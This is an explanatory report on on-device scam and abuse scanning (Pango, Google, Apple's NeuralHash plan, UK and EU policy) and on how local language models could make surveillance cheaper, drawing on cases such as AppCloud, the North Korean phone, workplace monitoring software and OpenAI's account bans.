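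Users can turn scanning off for each of the three apps, as Pango's help pages explain, and can uninstall Pango. But GovTech and DeepMind, not the user, determine through the training data what counts as a scam. Siew reports that they will keep retraining the model as fraudsters change their methods. The detector needs this retraining to stay useful, but it also means that the software a user agreed to in November may flag different things by March.

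### Google's detectors on Android

Google already had a scam detector in its own Messages app. According to Google's *New AI-Powered Scam Detection Features to Help Protect You on Android*, the detector is on by default, runs on the phone and reads only conversations with people who aren't in the owner's contacts. When it finds a suspicious pattern, it warns the owner, who can dismiss the warning or report and block the sender.

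Google may still process messages elsewhere when the phone scans them locally. The Stack quotes Google as saying that it "may also ephemerally process the contents of unencrypted messages" to find spam, and use the resulting signals to train its models. A text from the clinic usually arrives as an unencrypted SMS, so Google's separate spam filter could process it even if the local detector examines it privately.

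The detector for phone calls checks calls from unknown numbers for the same sort of gradual manipulation. Google introduced it turned off by default and made it beep during calls so that the other person would know it was on. Software in this field rarely notifies the other party. A clinic that texts a patient, for example, can't tell whether Pango has scanned the message.

Google has since moved some of this work to its Gemini models. Google's *Staying One Step Ahead* describes Gemini-powered scam detection on the Pixel 10 and other phones, with Samsung's Galaxy S26 to follow. In October 2026, Google announced more message alerts and protection against callers who pretend to be a bank (Pogorelec, 2026, *Android adds AI-powered scam alerts, hangs up on bank impostors*). Users can't tell from the Gemini name alone where their messages go.

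### How often the warnings would be wrong

Punto Informatico noted in October that Google had published no detailed figures on how well the Singapore detector works or how often it raises false alarms. Posttoday reports 89% accuracy but gives no source or method. The same article says the model became available on October 14, although Google and GovTech had only announced it by then, so the 89% figure needs some caution.

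An accuracy figure would mean little unless the reader knew how common scams were in the test. If one conversation in 1,000 were a scam, a program that never warned anyone would be 99.9% accurate.

More useful figures are the share of scams that the detector catches and the share of innocent conversations that it wrongly flags. Suppose that a million people use it and each has 20 conversations a month, that one conversation in 1,000 is a scam, and that the detector catches 89% of scams and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. These are assumptions for illustration and not measurements of Pango. In a month:

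- scams caught = 20,000 × 0.89 = 17,800
- false alarms = 19,980,000 × 0.01 = 199,800
- share of warnings that are right = 17,800 ÷ (17,800 + 199,800) = 8%

The detector might still be a good product even though more than nine out of ten of its warnings would be wrong, because it would catch most scams and show each user a false warning only about once every five months. If it wrongly flagged 11% of innocent conversations, each user would get about two false warnings a month, and many people would start to ignore them. GovTech's *How Jian Ming is tackling scams at their roots*, which describes its wider work against scams, warns that a system that is too aggressive "generates false positives that erode trust", while one that is too cautious misses real scams.

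Google's decision to leave out contacts helps a great deal. If four-fifths of all conversations are with contacts, and none of those are scams, skipping them would remove 160,000 of the 199,800 false alarms and raise the share of correct warnings to 31%. In practice, some conversations with contacts are scams, because fraudsters also take over people's accounts and write to their friends.

Some false alarms are hard to avoid. A text saying "Please ring us today and have your date of birth ready" could come from a clinic or a thief, and both would probably write from a number that isn't saved on the phone.

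The same mistakes are much worse if the software reports what it finds to an authority. The authority would receive almost 200,000 innocent conversations a month, and someone would have to read them to find out that they were innocent. A phone's owner can dismiss a mistaken warning in a second, usually without anyone else learning of it, but may not know about a mistaken report until an investigator calls.

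### Apple's 2021 plan

Apple proposed a reporting system of this kind on August 5, 2021, to find pictures of child sexual abuse that people were uploading to iCloud Photos, its online photo storage. The system used perceptual hashing rather than a language model. Perceptual hashing turns a picture into a short number that stays the same if someone resizes or slightly compresses the picture. Apple called its method NeuralHash because a neural network performed the first step.

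The plan had these steps:

1. Child-safety organisations would supply the hashes of known abuse pictures. After early criticism, Apple said it would use only hashes that organisations under at least two different governments had both supplied.
2. Apple would scramble the list with a secret key and put a copy on every phone.
3. Before uploading a photo, the phone would compute its hash, compare it with the scrambled list and attach the encrypted result to the upload. The phone itself couldn't tell whether the photo had matched.
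4. Apple could open the results only after an account had about 30 matches.
5. An Apple employee would then check reduced copies of the matching photos. If they did show abuse, Apple would close the account and report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children.

The limit in the fourth step was mathematical. Each match gave Apple one point on a secret curve whose position contained the key. Just as it takes two points to fix a straight line, it would take 30 to fix Apple's curve, and 29 would reveal nothing about the key.

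This limit also reduced false alarms. In Apple's tests, 3 out of 100 million ordinary pictures wrongly matched the list, but the company assumed a much worse rate of one in a million. At that rate, someone with 100,000 photos would average 0.1 false matches, far below the limit of 30. Apple estimated the chance of wrongly flagging a given account at less than one in a trillion per year.

That estimate covers accidental matches and is much less useful for judging the risk that someone will deliberately make harmless pictures that match. Within two weeks of the announcement, people had extracted a version of NeuralHash from Apple's existing software and produced two quite different pictures with the same hash. Apple replied that this wasn't the final version and that a second, secret check on its servers would catch such fakes.

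Apple paused the plan in September 2021 after protests from security researchers and civil liberties groups, and abandoned it in December 2022. In 2023, it told a campaign group that scanning everyone's stored photos would create new vulnerabilities for data thieves to exploit. It also said that looking for one type of content could create demand to look for others, as critics had argued since the plan's first week.

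Apple kept another feature, now called Communication Safety, from the same announcement. An image classifier, a program trained to sort pictures into categories, checks pictures a child sends or receives for nudity. If it finds any, it blurs the picture and warns the child. Apple doesn't learn that this has happened.

### The argument of *Bugs in Our Pockets*

Abelson, Anderson and twelve other computer-security specialists wrote *Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021) in response to plans like Apple's. They conclude that client-side scanning "neither guarantees efficacious crime prevention nor prevents surveillance". The group includes Whitfield Diffie and Ronald Rivest, who helped invent the kind of cryptography that secures most internet traffic.

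1. Encryption is supposed to ensure that only the sender and the receiver learn what a message contains. A scanner that reports matches gives some of that knowledge to a third party. The encryption still works, but it no longer achieves its purpose.
2. A scanner on a server can read only what people upload. A scanner on a phone could also read drafts, notes and photos that the owner never meant to share. Apple limited its scanner to photos on their way to iCloud, but a later update could have removed that limit.
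3. The technology works equally well for any target. A list of hashes could just as easily contain political cartoons, and a government that knows the scanner exists can demand additions.
4. Outsiders can't easily check the list. The law forbids them to possess the original pictures, and publishing the hashes would help offenders avoid them.
5. Offenders have a copy of the scanner on their own phones. They can study it and alter their pictures until nothing matches. They could also send someone harmless-looking pictures that do match.
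6. Scanning therefore searches everyone's phone without any suspicion, while the people it is meant to catch have the best chance of avoiding it.

The second and third steps are predictions about what governments and companies would do, while the others are mainly about how the technology works. Someone could accept all the technical points and still think democratic governments would resist extending the list. The fifth step is less damaging than it may seem, because many offenders are careless. Providers find large numbers of known abuse pictures on ordinary services that are widely known to be scanned.

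Parts of the argument don't apply to Pango. Nobody has to install it, and it warns only the person who received the message, so it gives a third party no information unless the user reports something. The third and fifth steps still apply, because GovTech could train a later version to look for something else, and a fraudster can download the free app and rewrite a message until the message triggers no warning.

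### What the defenders reply

Child-safety organisations focus on the harm to children. When Apple announced its plan, the head of the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children said that it had "lifesaving potential for children". These organisations also want to preserve existing detection. Companies have long scanned unencrypted services for abuse pictures, and each service that adopts end-to-end encryption removes a source of reports. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such pictures and has them removed, favours checking pictures on the device before the app encrypts them.

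Hany Farid, who helped develop PhotoDNA, the best-known system for matching abuse pictures, compares scanning with the spam and malware filters that people accept. Companies have used PhotoDNA since 2009, and Farid argues that the predicted slide into general censorship hasn't happened. That is evidence, but it comes from scanners on companies' servers, so it can't show what governments would ask for if every phone had a scanner.

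In *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms*, a more technical reply from 2022, Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson argue that the risks depend on the design and that many are manageable. Both then held senior technical posts in British intelligence and cybersecurity. They suggest, for example, that several child-protection groups in different countries could approve the list, so that no single government controlled it. They also suggest using language models on the phone to recognise grooming, in which an adult wins a child's trust to abuse them. The phone would warn the child and encourage them to report the conversation, and the provider would see nothing unless the child did. Four years later, Pango uses much the same design against fraud.

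*Public Verification for Private Hash Matching* (Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer, 2023) presents cryptographic proofs that would let a phone's owner confirm, without seeing the secret list, that particular child-safety groups had approved every entry on it. Another proof could show that a particular lawful picture isn't on the list. These methods answer much of the fourth step for a list of known pictures. But the owner still has to trust the groups, and a country could pass a law requiring a different list.

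Apple never launched its photo-matching system, so the test that would settle the dispute has not happened. The two sides agree on more than their public argument suggests. Critics worry far less about software that warns a child about a picture than about software that reports it to the police, and Communication Safety, which gives such warnings, has drawn far less protest than the photo-matching plan did.

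### Britain's plan to block nude images

The United Kingdom now wants to require blocking on the phone. On June 8, 2026, the government began negotiating with Apple and Google over how to make it impossible for children to take, send or view nude images on their devices. It gave the companies three months and threatened legislation, including fines, if they fell short. It also said it would explore making technology executives criminally liable as a last resort.

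Lisa Nandy, the culture secretary, told Parliament on September 8 that the companies had made "significant commitments" but hadn't gone far enough, according to The Next Web's *UK will legislate to make Apple and Google block nude images*. The government would therefore write a law. The UK government's *UK to have world's strongest online child safety laws*, published the next day, sets out three principles:

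- No one under 18 should be able to take, view or send nude images. The block must cover every feature of the device, including the camera and apps from other companies.
- The filters must be on by default, so that parents don't have to do anything.
- The only way to turn the block off should be for an adult to prove their age through a reliable check.

The plan responds to a change in how abuse happens. The UK government cites the Internet Watch Foundation's finding that 91% of reports of online child sexual abuse in 2024 contained pictures the children had made themselves. The foundation's service for removing such pictures received 19 reports of sexual blackmail in 2022 and 394 in 2025. Matching against a list would do little to prevent this, because a picture a child has just taken isn't on any list, but a classifier can recognise nudity in new pictures.

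Apple said it had told British officials about its plans to strengthen Communication Safety, which now also works in some apps from other companies. Google said it was pleased with the progress so far and stressed the need to protect privacy and access to information. According to The Next Web, the companies have also raised the problem of pictures that people wouldn't want blocked, such as holiday photos or a picture for a doctor.

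The three principles don't require the phone to report anyone, so the British filter would send much less information than the scanner Apple planned in 2021. But it would examine many more images. Apple would have compared photos being uploaded to iCloud with a list of known illegal images, while the British filter would have to check everything the camera captures and any picture that any app displays.

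Olejnik, who was sceptical of cloud providers' promises, told The Guardian that client-side scanning is the "least evil approach", but that it creates "an infrastructure to scan content of messages". A later law could require the same filter to keep a count of blocked pictures or notify a parent, and either would take only a small change to the software. The campaign group Big Brother Watch criticised the plan, describing it as digital ID checks and surveillance software.

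For adults, the age check could be a greater privacy risk than the filter. The filter can work without sending data anywhere, but a phone can't easily establish its owner's age without outside evidence, such as a document, a face scan or confirmation from a bank. Adults would have to go through that check before photographing their own bodies, even to send a clinic a picture of a rash. How much data this creates depends on whether the checker keeps the evidence or only tells the phone that the owner is an adult.

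"Impossible" is also a very demanding standard. A classifier gives each picture a score, and the designer chooses the score at which the phone blocks it. Lowering that score lets fewer nude pictures through but blocks more beach photos. No setting eliminates both kinds of mistake, so a law that insisted on letting no nude pictures through would push companies to block many harmless ones.

As of the September announcement, the government hadn't decided which devices the law would cover and gave no date for introducing it. If the companies build the protections themselves while officials draft the bill, the government will reconsider whether it needs a law.

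### What the European Union allows

The European dispute is mostly about reporting. From 2021, a temporary EU law let companies scan users' messages for child sexual abuse material despite the usual rules on confidential communications. The law expired in April 2026, after the European Parliament rejected an extension in March, but companies kept scanning without clear legal protection.

Parliament revived the law in July 2026 through a procedure in which only an absolute majority of all members could stop it, so absences counted in its favour. The Record's *Europe revives law allowing big tech to scan for CSAM* (2026) reports that the law passed even though more of the members present voted against it than for it. The law allows companies such as Google, Meta and Microsoft to continue scanning until 2028.

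The temporary law permits this scanning but doesn't require it, and it excludes end-to-end encrypted services such as Signal. A company that can read messages on its servers doesn't need to scan them on the phone, but the maker of an encrypted app could scan them only there. The law therefore doesn't cover the messages that are the main reason for client-side scanning.

A permanent regulation could change that. The European Commission proposed one in 2022 that would let authorities order a service to look for abuse material, even in encrypted messages. Parliament adopted a position in November 2023 that protected encrypted messages. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed on its position in November 2025. That position dropped compulsory scanning and would make voluntary scanning permanent.

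Negotiators had still made little progress on the permanent law in July 2026, according to The Record. Simeon de Brouwer of European Digital Rights, an association of civil liberties groups, warned that in its most extreme form the law could force companies to scan encrypted conversations. Catherine De Bolle, the head of the EU police agency Europol, called the existing detection and reporting "vital for the protection of children". Her argument supports continuing to scan unencrypted services, but it doesn't by itself show that scanning phones would be worth the risks.

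### What a language model would add

Most of these systems don't use a language model.

| System | What it examines | How it decides | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| AntiScam Pango | Notifications from three messaging apps | A small filter, then a language model | Warns the user |
| Scam detection in Google Messages | Conversations with people who aren't contacts | AI on the phone, including Gemini models on some phones | Warns the user |
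| Apple's abandoned 2021 plan | Photos on their way to iCloud | Matching with known pictures | Reports the user after about 30 matches and a human check |
| Apple's Communication Safety | Pictures that children send or receive | Image classifier | Blurs the picture and warns the child |
| The British plan | The camera and all apps on a child's device | Nudity detection, probably by an image classifier | Blocks the picture |
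| Voluntary scanning in the EU | Unencrypted messages, on companies' servers | Mainly matching and classifiers | Companies can report the user |

Matching finds copies of material that someone has already identified, and a classifier finds content in the categories its developers trained it on. A language model can assess what a conversation means, even if its wording is new. This is why it can catch the fake recruiter, and why Levy and Robinson wanted one to detect grooming. An adult who asks a child about school and then suggests keeping the chat secret may use no word that a filter would flag.

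The same ability makes the third step of Abelson and colleagues' argument more serious. To make Apple's system look for political material, someone would have had to collect the pictures and add their hashes, and the system would still have missed new pictures. With a general language model, changing the instruction from "find attempts to obtain money by deception" to "find plans to attend a protest" might be enough. A narrowly trained model like Pango's would probably need retraining first, but an ordinary update could deliver the retrained model.

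Checking what the scanner looks for would also become harder. The proofs that Scheffler and colleagues designed depend on a list with definite entries, and a language model has no such list of the conversations it will flag. An advantage of running the model locally is that researchers can extract it from a phone and test it on thousands of examples, but they might never try the one subject that a government had secretly added.

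Language models can also explain their decisions, as Pango does when it points to the suspicious parts of a chat. This helps users spot mistaken warnings. If a system reported users to officials, the same explanation would give the officials a readable account of a private conversation, even when the model had misunderstood it.

A language model might reduce some of the mistakes that worry Apple and Google in Britain. A classifier that only detects bare skin can't tell whether a picture is for a doctor. A language model could let the picture through if a clinic had asked for a photo of a rash, but it would have to read the conversation with the clinic to find that out.

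## Devices that report to someone other than their owner

Pango warns only the person holding the phone. Other software reports its findings to an employer, an advertiser, a government or a partner. Critics of local models expect them to make such monitoring cheaper, more widespread and harder to notice, mainly because a model can do the reading that people used to do.

### Why listening was the expensive part

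Schneier (2023), in *The Internet Enabled Mass Surveillance. AI Will Enable Mass Spying*, distinguishes surveillance from spying using the example of a private detective. The detective could conduct surveillance by listing where someone went, whom they talked to and what they bought, or spy by recording what people said, for example with a microphone hidden in a home. (Lyon instead distinguishes the two by secrecy.) Phones and credit cards made surveillance cheap years ago because computers can store and sort locations and payments, but spying still needed someone to listen to the recordings.

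Language models can do that listening. They can reduce an hour-long meeting to a page, or sort millions of conversations by topic. Schneier expects companies and governments to save everything and ask questions about it later, such as who discussed a protest in the past month. In *AI and Spying*, two years after making this argument, Schneier (2026) still described mass spying as about to begin. Meta's use of AI chats to choose advertisements fits his prediction, but people have those chats with a chatbot that runs on Meta's servers.

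Bankston and Soltani (2014), in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, put prices on an earlier change of this kind. They started from *United States v. Jones*, a 2012 Supreme Court case in which police had tracked a car by GPS for 28 days. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that before computers, the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Following someone for a month simply cost too much. Bankston and Soltani estimated how much:

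| Method | Cost for 28 days | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Five cars following secretly | $184,800 | $275.00 |
| One car following a radio beeper | $70,760 | $105.30 |
| GPS device on the car | $240 | $0.36 |
| Phone location from the carrier Sprint | $30 | $0.04 |

They propose a rule of thumb for American courts. If a new surveillance technique costs a tenth as much as the old one, or less, it violates a reasonable expectation of privacy, and the constitutional limits on searches should apply. GPS tracking meets this test because it costs about 1/300 as much as a beeper. They admit that the factor of ten is somewhat arbitrary.

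Their estimates leave out the cost of reviewing what the police collect, which matters little for a car's location but a great deal for speech. If a hidden microphone recorded eight hours of talk a day for 28 days, listening to all 224 hours would cost $11,200 at their rate of $50 an hour for an FBI agent. If a model wrote a 100-word summary of each hour, an agent reading 200 words a minute would finish in 112 minutes, at a cost of about $93. This is 120 times cheaper, before counting electricity or the time spent checking the summaries against the recordings.

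Bankston and Soltani limited their rule to location tracking, though they hoped it might be useful for other techniques. The rule also wouldn't restrain an employer or a partner, because the Fourth Amendment binds only the government.

The saving would be much the same if the model ran in a data centre, but a local model removes the charge for each request, the upload, and the need for an account with a provider. Picovoice, which sells an image-reading model for devices, advertises no image upload and "no per-query cost" in *picoVLM On-device Vision-Language Model*.

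### An hour of speech in three sizes

The argument that local models make monitoring harder to notice depends on how much data has to leave the device. The figures below are an illustration. They assume that software compresses speech to 16,000 bits a second, that people speak 150 words a minute, and that a word takes up six bytes. For one hour:

- recording = 16,000 × 3,600 ÷ 8 = 7.2 million bytes, or 7.2 MB
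- transcript = 150 × 60 × 6 = 54,000 bytes, or 54 KB
- 100-word summary = 100 × 6 = 600 bytes

The summary is 12,000 times smaller than the recording. Over a month with eight hours of speech a day, the differences add up:

| What the device sends | Data in a month | What the watcher has to get through |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings | 1.7 GB | 240 hours of audio |
| Transcripts | 13 MB | 2.16 million words |
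| Summaries | 144 KB | 24,000 words |

Someone with a small data allowance would probably notice an extra 1.7 GB, but few people would notice 144 KB, which is smaller than an ordinary photo.

However, most of the gain in secrecy comes from turning speech into text, which phones could do before they had language models. A month's transcript takes up 13 megabytes, which is already easy to hide among app updates and advertisements. The language model mainly reduces the watcher's reading time, from about 180 hours for a transcript of 2.16 million words to about two hours for a summary of 24,000.

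A small upload can still expose the watcher. Investigators who decrypt the traffic would find readable sentences about the phone's owner, which are harder to explain away than technical data. Producing the summary on the phone may also drain the battery faster. The summary can be wrong, and a watcher who wants to check it needs the original recording. That means either uploading the 7.2 MB recording or leaving it on the phone, where someone could find it.

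### AppCloud on budget Samsung phones

In December 2026, the Beirut digital rights organisation SMEX published an investigation of AppCloud, a system preinstalled on cheap Samsung Galaxy phones in South-West Asia and North Africa. Ghandour and Belesi report in *Voracious Cavities* that AppCloud profiles the phone's owner and installs more software without the owner's permission. It relies on Aura, an advertising platform from the Israeli company ironSource, which the American company Unity bought in 2022.

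Unity says that more than two billion devices have included Aura. Antipov (2026), in *Вы не устанавливали, а удалить не можете*, notes that this total covers the platform's whole history up to December 2024. Unity counted 450 million monthly users in May 2024. Makers and carriers also install Aura under other names, such as Moto App Manager on Motorola phones.

Ghandour and Belesi took apart the software's code and examined the databases and system files on affected phones. They also intercepted network traffic using rooted phones, which give researchers control that the manufacturer normally withholds. They distinguish what they found in the code from what they saw a phone do.

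| Finding | Evidence |
|---|---|
| During setup, the system records consent to marketing without showing the owner a consent screen | In the code; they also saw the marketing setting on a running phone |
| It downloads and installs a 29.6 MB package with no notice | Captured as it happened |
| The phone sends its permanent hardware number, a list of installed apps, and a guess at the owner's gender and age group to servers in the United States | Seen in traffic |
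| Aura gives each phone a private identifier that could recognise an owner who resets their advertising ID | In the code; not yet tested with a real reset |
| An app that arrived this way shared the advertising ID with outside advertising networks the first time it ran | Seen on a running phone |

The operators can also change what they collect from a particular phone. For example, a setting on their servers controls whether a phone sends its hardware number. Finding nothing on one test phone is therefore weak evidence about other phones, and the newest version is harder to test because it can detect rooted phones.

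Ghandour and Belesi say their evidence supports a claim of commercial surveillance, but they don't claim state espionage. They also say that owners can't remove AppCloud without rooting the phone. Antipov says owners can disable AppCloud from a computer with a standard developer tool, though a system update may bring it back.

In May 2025, SMEX asked Samsung for, among other things, an effective opt-out and a way to remove AppCloud without losing the warranty, according to the web summary that Daoud (2026) posted with the investigation. Samsung issued a statement but, according to TRT World's *Your affordable Samsung might be tracking more than you think*, didn't explain what AppCloud collects or why owners can't remove it. Unity says Aura meets two recognised security standards. Those standards mostly concern how well a company protects the data it holds, so meeting them doesn't address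 the complaint that owners never agreed to share that data.

None of this requires a language model. A guess at someone's age group is very simple derived data, and a local model would add little to what AppCloud collects now. The names of 100 installed apps take up about 3 KB, so a phone can send the whole list to a server for analysis.

A local model would be useful to the operators if they wanted to profile people from their photos or messages, which are too bulky to upload unnoticed from millions of cheap phones. Getting the model onto those phones would be difficult, because even at 2 bits per parameter, a model with 3 billion parameters takes up 750 MB, about 25 times the size of the package that the researchers caught. Many budget phones would also have trouble running it. It would be easier to use a model that the phone's maker had already installed for other purposes, if the advertising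 software had enough system privileges to do so.

Investigators would then have more trouble working out what a phone was sending. They can search the traffic for a hardware number because it is a fixed string, but the phone could send a conclusion such as "probably pregnant" as a single digit that only the server's operator knows how to interpret.

Even without such tricks, reading a phone's traffic can take a lot of work. NowSecure's *What the Transsion Telemetry Research Means for Mobile Security* describes phones from the Chinese maker Transsion that sent heavily encrypted reports, which researchers could read only after recovering the keys from the phone's software. The reports included the owner's precise location, which app was on the screen from moment to moment, and which app had opened the camera.

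### The North Korean phone

The phone's maker and its partners control AppCloud for commercial reasons, whereas in North Korea the state has this kind of control over phones. Daily NK, a news organisation in Seoul, smuggled a phone out of the country in late 2024, and the BBC later examined it. Fortune (2025) relays the main finding that the phone takes a screenshot every five minutes and saves it in a file that the user can see but only the authorities can open.

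NDTV's *Smuggled North Korean Phone Reveals Extreme Censorship, Surveillance* (2025) describes a phone that runs a modified version of Android and connects to a closed national network instead of the internet. If someone types "South Korea", the phone changes it to "puppet state". A list of forbidden words is enough to do this, so there is no reason to assume that the phone contains a language model.

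Recall takes screenshots far more often than the North Korean phone does, but who controls them matters more. Recall's users can search the screenshots, delete them or turn the feature off, while on the phone only the state can do these things. Both store the screenshots locally, but in North Korea that does nothing to protect the user.

One phone can't show how often officials look at the pictures, but some rough arithmetic suggests that they could look at only a fraction of them. Suppose that a million people each use such a phone for four hours a day. Each phone would store 48 pictures a day, or 1,440 a month. If an official needed two seconds per picture, the monthly workload would be:

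1,440 × 1,000,000 × 2 seconds = 800,000 hours

That is full-time work for about 5,000 people, and most of the pictures would show nothing of interest.

A local model that could read images could describe each picture when the phone took it and mark the few that showed a South Korean drama or a complaint about food prices. An official who stopped someone in the street could then see a short list of those pictures within seconds. The phone wouldn't need a connection, which makes a local model more useful here than one in a data centre. False alarms would be common, and the people they affected would have little chance of contesting them.

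Full automation might not change people's behaviour much, though. Schneier argues that people conform and censor themselves when they know someone is watching. A file that the user can see but not open may already have that effect, even if no official ever reads it.

### Monitoring at work

Most people are more likely to be monitored by an employer than by anyone else. Bussewitz (2026) reports for the Associated Press, in *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways*, that thousands of employers use software to track their workers' location, output and communications. Managers at one clinic tracked the number and length of a pharmacist's appointments, then told the pharmacist to spend less time with patients.

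Monitoring someone through a device was already easy before anyone added a language model. Michele Molè, who studies employment law, told Scientific American that installing a monitoring app can be as easy as downloading Spotify. According to Lansing (2026), in *Are You Sure You’re Not Being Surveilled At Work?*, research and labour groups named dozens of such products in their October 2026 report, *Bossware Comes to California*.

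Employers are now buying software that analyses what it records about employees. Burger King announced a headset chatbot called Patty that tracks whether cashiers say "please" and "thank you" (KESQ, *Your boss is watching you*, 2026). In January 2026, the monitoring company WebWork released a feature that continuously analyses everything its software records about employees. According to AZ Big Media, managers no longer need to look through dashboards to get its findings. That claim is promotional, but it fits Schneier's prediction that software would replace the people who reviewed the records.

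These products are evidence of automated reading, but not evidence that a model runs on the worker's own device. A headset could instead send sound to a server. Some employers choose "on-premise" monitoring software to keep the data in-house, but that software isn't local to the worker's device either. WorkTime, which sells it, says it runs on the company's servers.

A fully local version exists as free software. According to its ecosyste.ms listing, *FocusLens* is a Mac program that takes periodic screenshots, records everything the user types, and passes both to an image-reading model on the same computer. The model sorts the activity and builds a searchable timeline. FocusLens is for people who want to track their own work, and it probably has very few users, since the listing showed a single "star" from other developers in spring 2026. But it shows that someone can assemble such a tool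 from free parts. To turn it into monitoring software, an employer would mainly need to add a way to send the timeline to a manager.

Workers might gain some privacy if monitoring software analysed their data with a local model and reported only to their employer. Bussewitz cites an investigation by three American universities, which found that common monitoring programs shared workers' names and email addresses with hundreds of outside companies. Northeastern University, one of the three, adds that such companies may use the data to infer more, such as how committed someone is to their job. With local analysis, those companies would get nothing, so data-privacy risk would fall. Surveillance would stay the same or increase, because the employer would still know at least as much as before.

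California has passed four laws that set some first limits on automation at work, according to Lansing. Rules on how employers may use monitoring can apply wherever the model runs, but they are harder to enforce when the software leaves no trace outside the laptop, because workers can't complain about monitoring they don't know about.

### Partners, cameras and glasses

FocusLens could do on a couple's shared computer what it does on one person's Mac, though this is an inference from the software's capabilities, not a reported case. As with Recall, a partner who knew the passcode could search the timeline instead of scrolling through messages.

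A spying app that stores data with a company leaves a customer account. Police can ask the company for its records, and the company can close the account. A partner who spies with a free local model has no such account. But that partner still needs access to the device, so changing the passcode and removing unfamiliar software still help against both kinds of spying.

Monitoring people with a camera now takes little skill. According to the ACLU of Florida, models that combine vision and language let camera owners give instructions in ordinary speech. An owner can ask for a text when the dog jumps on the couch or, more troublingly, for an alert "if a Black man enters the neighborhood". The ACLU also warns that the new models are unreliable, which could endanger a passer-by if a model describes them as suspicious.

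A single-board computer can run a local system that writes alerts about a camera's view. Smart glasses with a local model would raise the same surveillance issue wherever the wearer went. Keeping the pictures on the glasses would protect the people photographed from the manufacturer but not from the wearer, who could end up with a searchable description of everyone they had met.

### What a provider can detect

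A company that runs a model in the cloud can sometimes see that a customer is building a monitoring tool. OpenAI's *Operation "Peer Review"* (2025) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts, probably from China, whose operators wrote sales pitches for a tool that would search social media for calls for protests about human rights in China and pass the results to the Chinese authorities. They also asked ChatGPT to proofread claims that the findings had reached Chinese embassies and intelligence agents. OpenAI banned the accounts. Its rules forbid using its models for "communications surveillance, or unauthorized monitoring of individuals", according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025).

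The tool apparently didn't run on OpenAI's models. One operator used ChatGPT to fix its code, which most often referred to Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, running through Ollama. At 4 bits per parameter, the model would take up about 4 GB, so an ordinary laptop could run it. OpenAI couldn't tell whether anyone had put the tool into use, and neither could Meta, because people who download its models don't report what they do with them.

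The ban therefore stopped the operators from using ChatGPT to write copy and code, but the open-weight model that was supposed to do the monitoring remained available. OpenAI found the operation only because the operators used ChatGPT for this other work, and more careful developers would have used an open-weight model for that too.

Later cases follow the same pattern. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a user who wanted a proposal for a system that would compare transport bookings with police records and warn of travel by people the user called high-risk and Uyghur-related. OpenAI banned that user too. It says such users typically asked for designs or promotional material and did not use ChatGPT for the monitoring itself.

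OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) provides the most direct evidence that a state runs its own models for this purpose. A user with links to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to polish progress reports on campaigns against critics of the government. The reports mentioned 300 operators in one province and experiments with the open-weight models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. They described teams using AI for monitoring, profiling and other tasks, mainly with models they ran themselves. People often exaggerate in progress reports. OpenAI matched some of the online harassment in these to real posts but couldn't confirm which models the teams had used.

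"Local" also has a different meaning here, because the models would have run on the authorities' own computers. None of these reports describes a model running on a target's phone.

The same user had earlier asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, and it refused. About two weeks later the user returned with a progress report, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. One model's refusal does little to stop a well-staffed organisation that has access to other models.

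### Who watches the users

The provider can catch such people because it can see everyone's conversations. To connect the "Peer Review" accounts, OpenAI looked at what their users wrote, which language they used and what hours they worked, and concluded that several people may have shared one of the accounts. This comes close to Lyon's definition of surveillance. The purpose was protective, but OpenAI could use the same methods on a user who had done nothing wrong.

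It is hard for a company to monitor for threats without also monitoring innocent users. OpenAI says that a meaningful share of the threats it finds fall into a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating text or changing code, that could serve almost any purpose. It therefore looks for patterns in behaviour over time, and a company needs to know what usual behaviour looks like to find the unusual patterns. A government could also order the company to look for something other than threats. In the Maine case, agents had a suspect's harmless prompts and wanted OpenAI to find the account behind them.

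The more completely a design protects users' privacy from the provider, the less the provider can do to stop those users from harming others. This conflict also applies to models that run on servers. Servers like Apple's Private Cloud Compute hide prompts from their operator, so the operator can't see when a customer is planning to monitor dissidents.

Society loses only as much from giving up this oversight as the oversight achieves. In the published cases, people used ChatGPT to prepare for monitoring that they meant to do with other tools. These cases show that a provider can gather valuable intelligence about such plans, but there is much less evidence that its bans prevented any monitoring.

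### Watchers who already have servers

A government with its own data centre doesn't need a model on anybody's phone. In the North Korean example, reading the pictures would take 5,000 officials. At the 1.4 seconds per prompt that Fleshman and Lucas measured on a laptop's graphics processor, about 780 such processors could do it by working day and night:

1,440,000,000 × 1.4 seconds ÷ 2,592,000 seconds in a month = 778

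Most states could afford that. Their large saving comes from replacing people with a model, and where the model runs makes little difference to the cost.

Local models help such a government only where it can't easily collect the data. Sending the pictures at 100 KB each would take 144 MB a month per phone, which is a lot for a weak network, but sending only a list of suspicious pictures would take very little. The government also can't easily collect end-to-end encrypted messages, because it can read them only on the phones themselves. When the model runs on the phones, part of the surveillance also uses the batteries and processors of the people being watched.

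Language models on personal devices make a bigger difference to people who never had a data centre. A shop owner with ten employees could already buy monitoring software, but probably didn't have time to study what it recorded. A controlling partner had no staff to read through someone's messages, and might have hesitated to send them to a company. A free model on a laptop can read all of this material without sending it to anyone. That leaves no provider who might notice the surveillance, although the victim still might.
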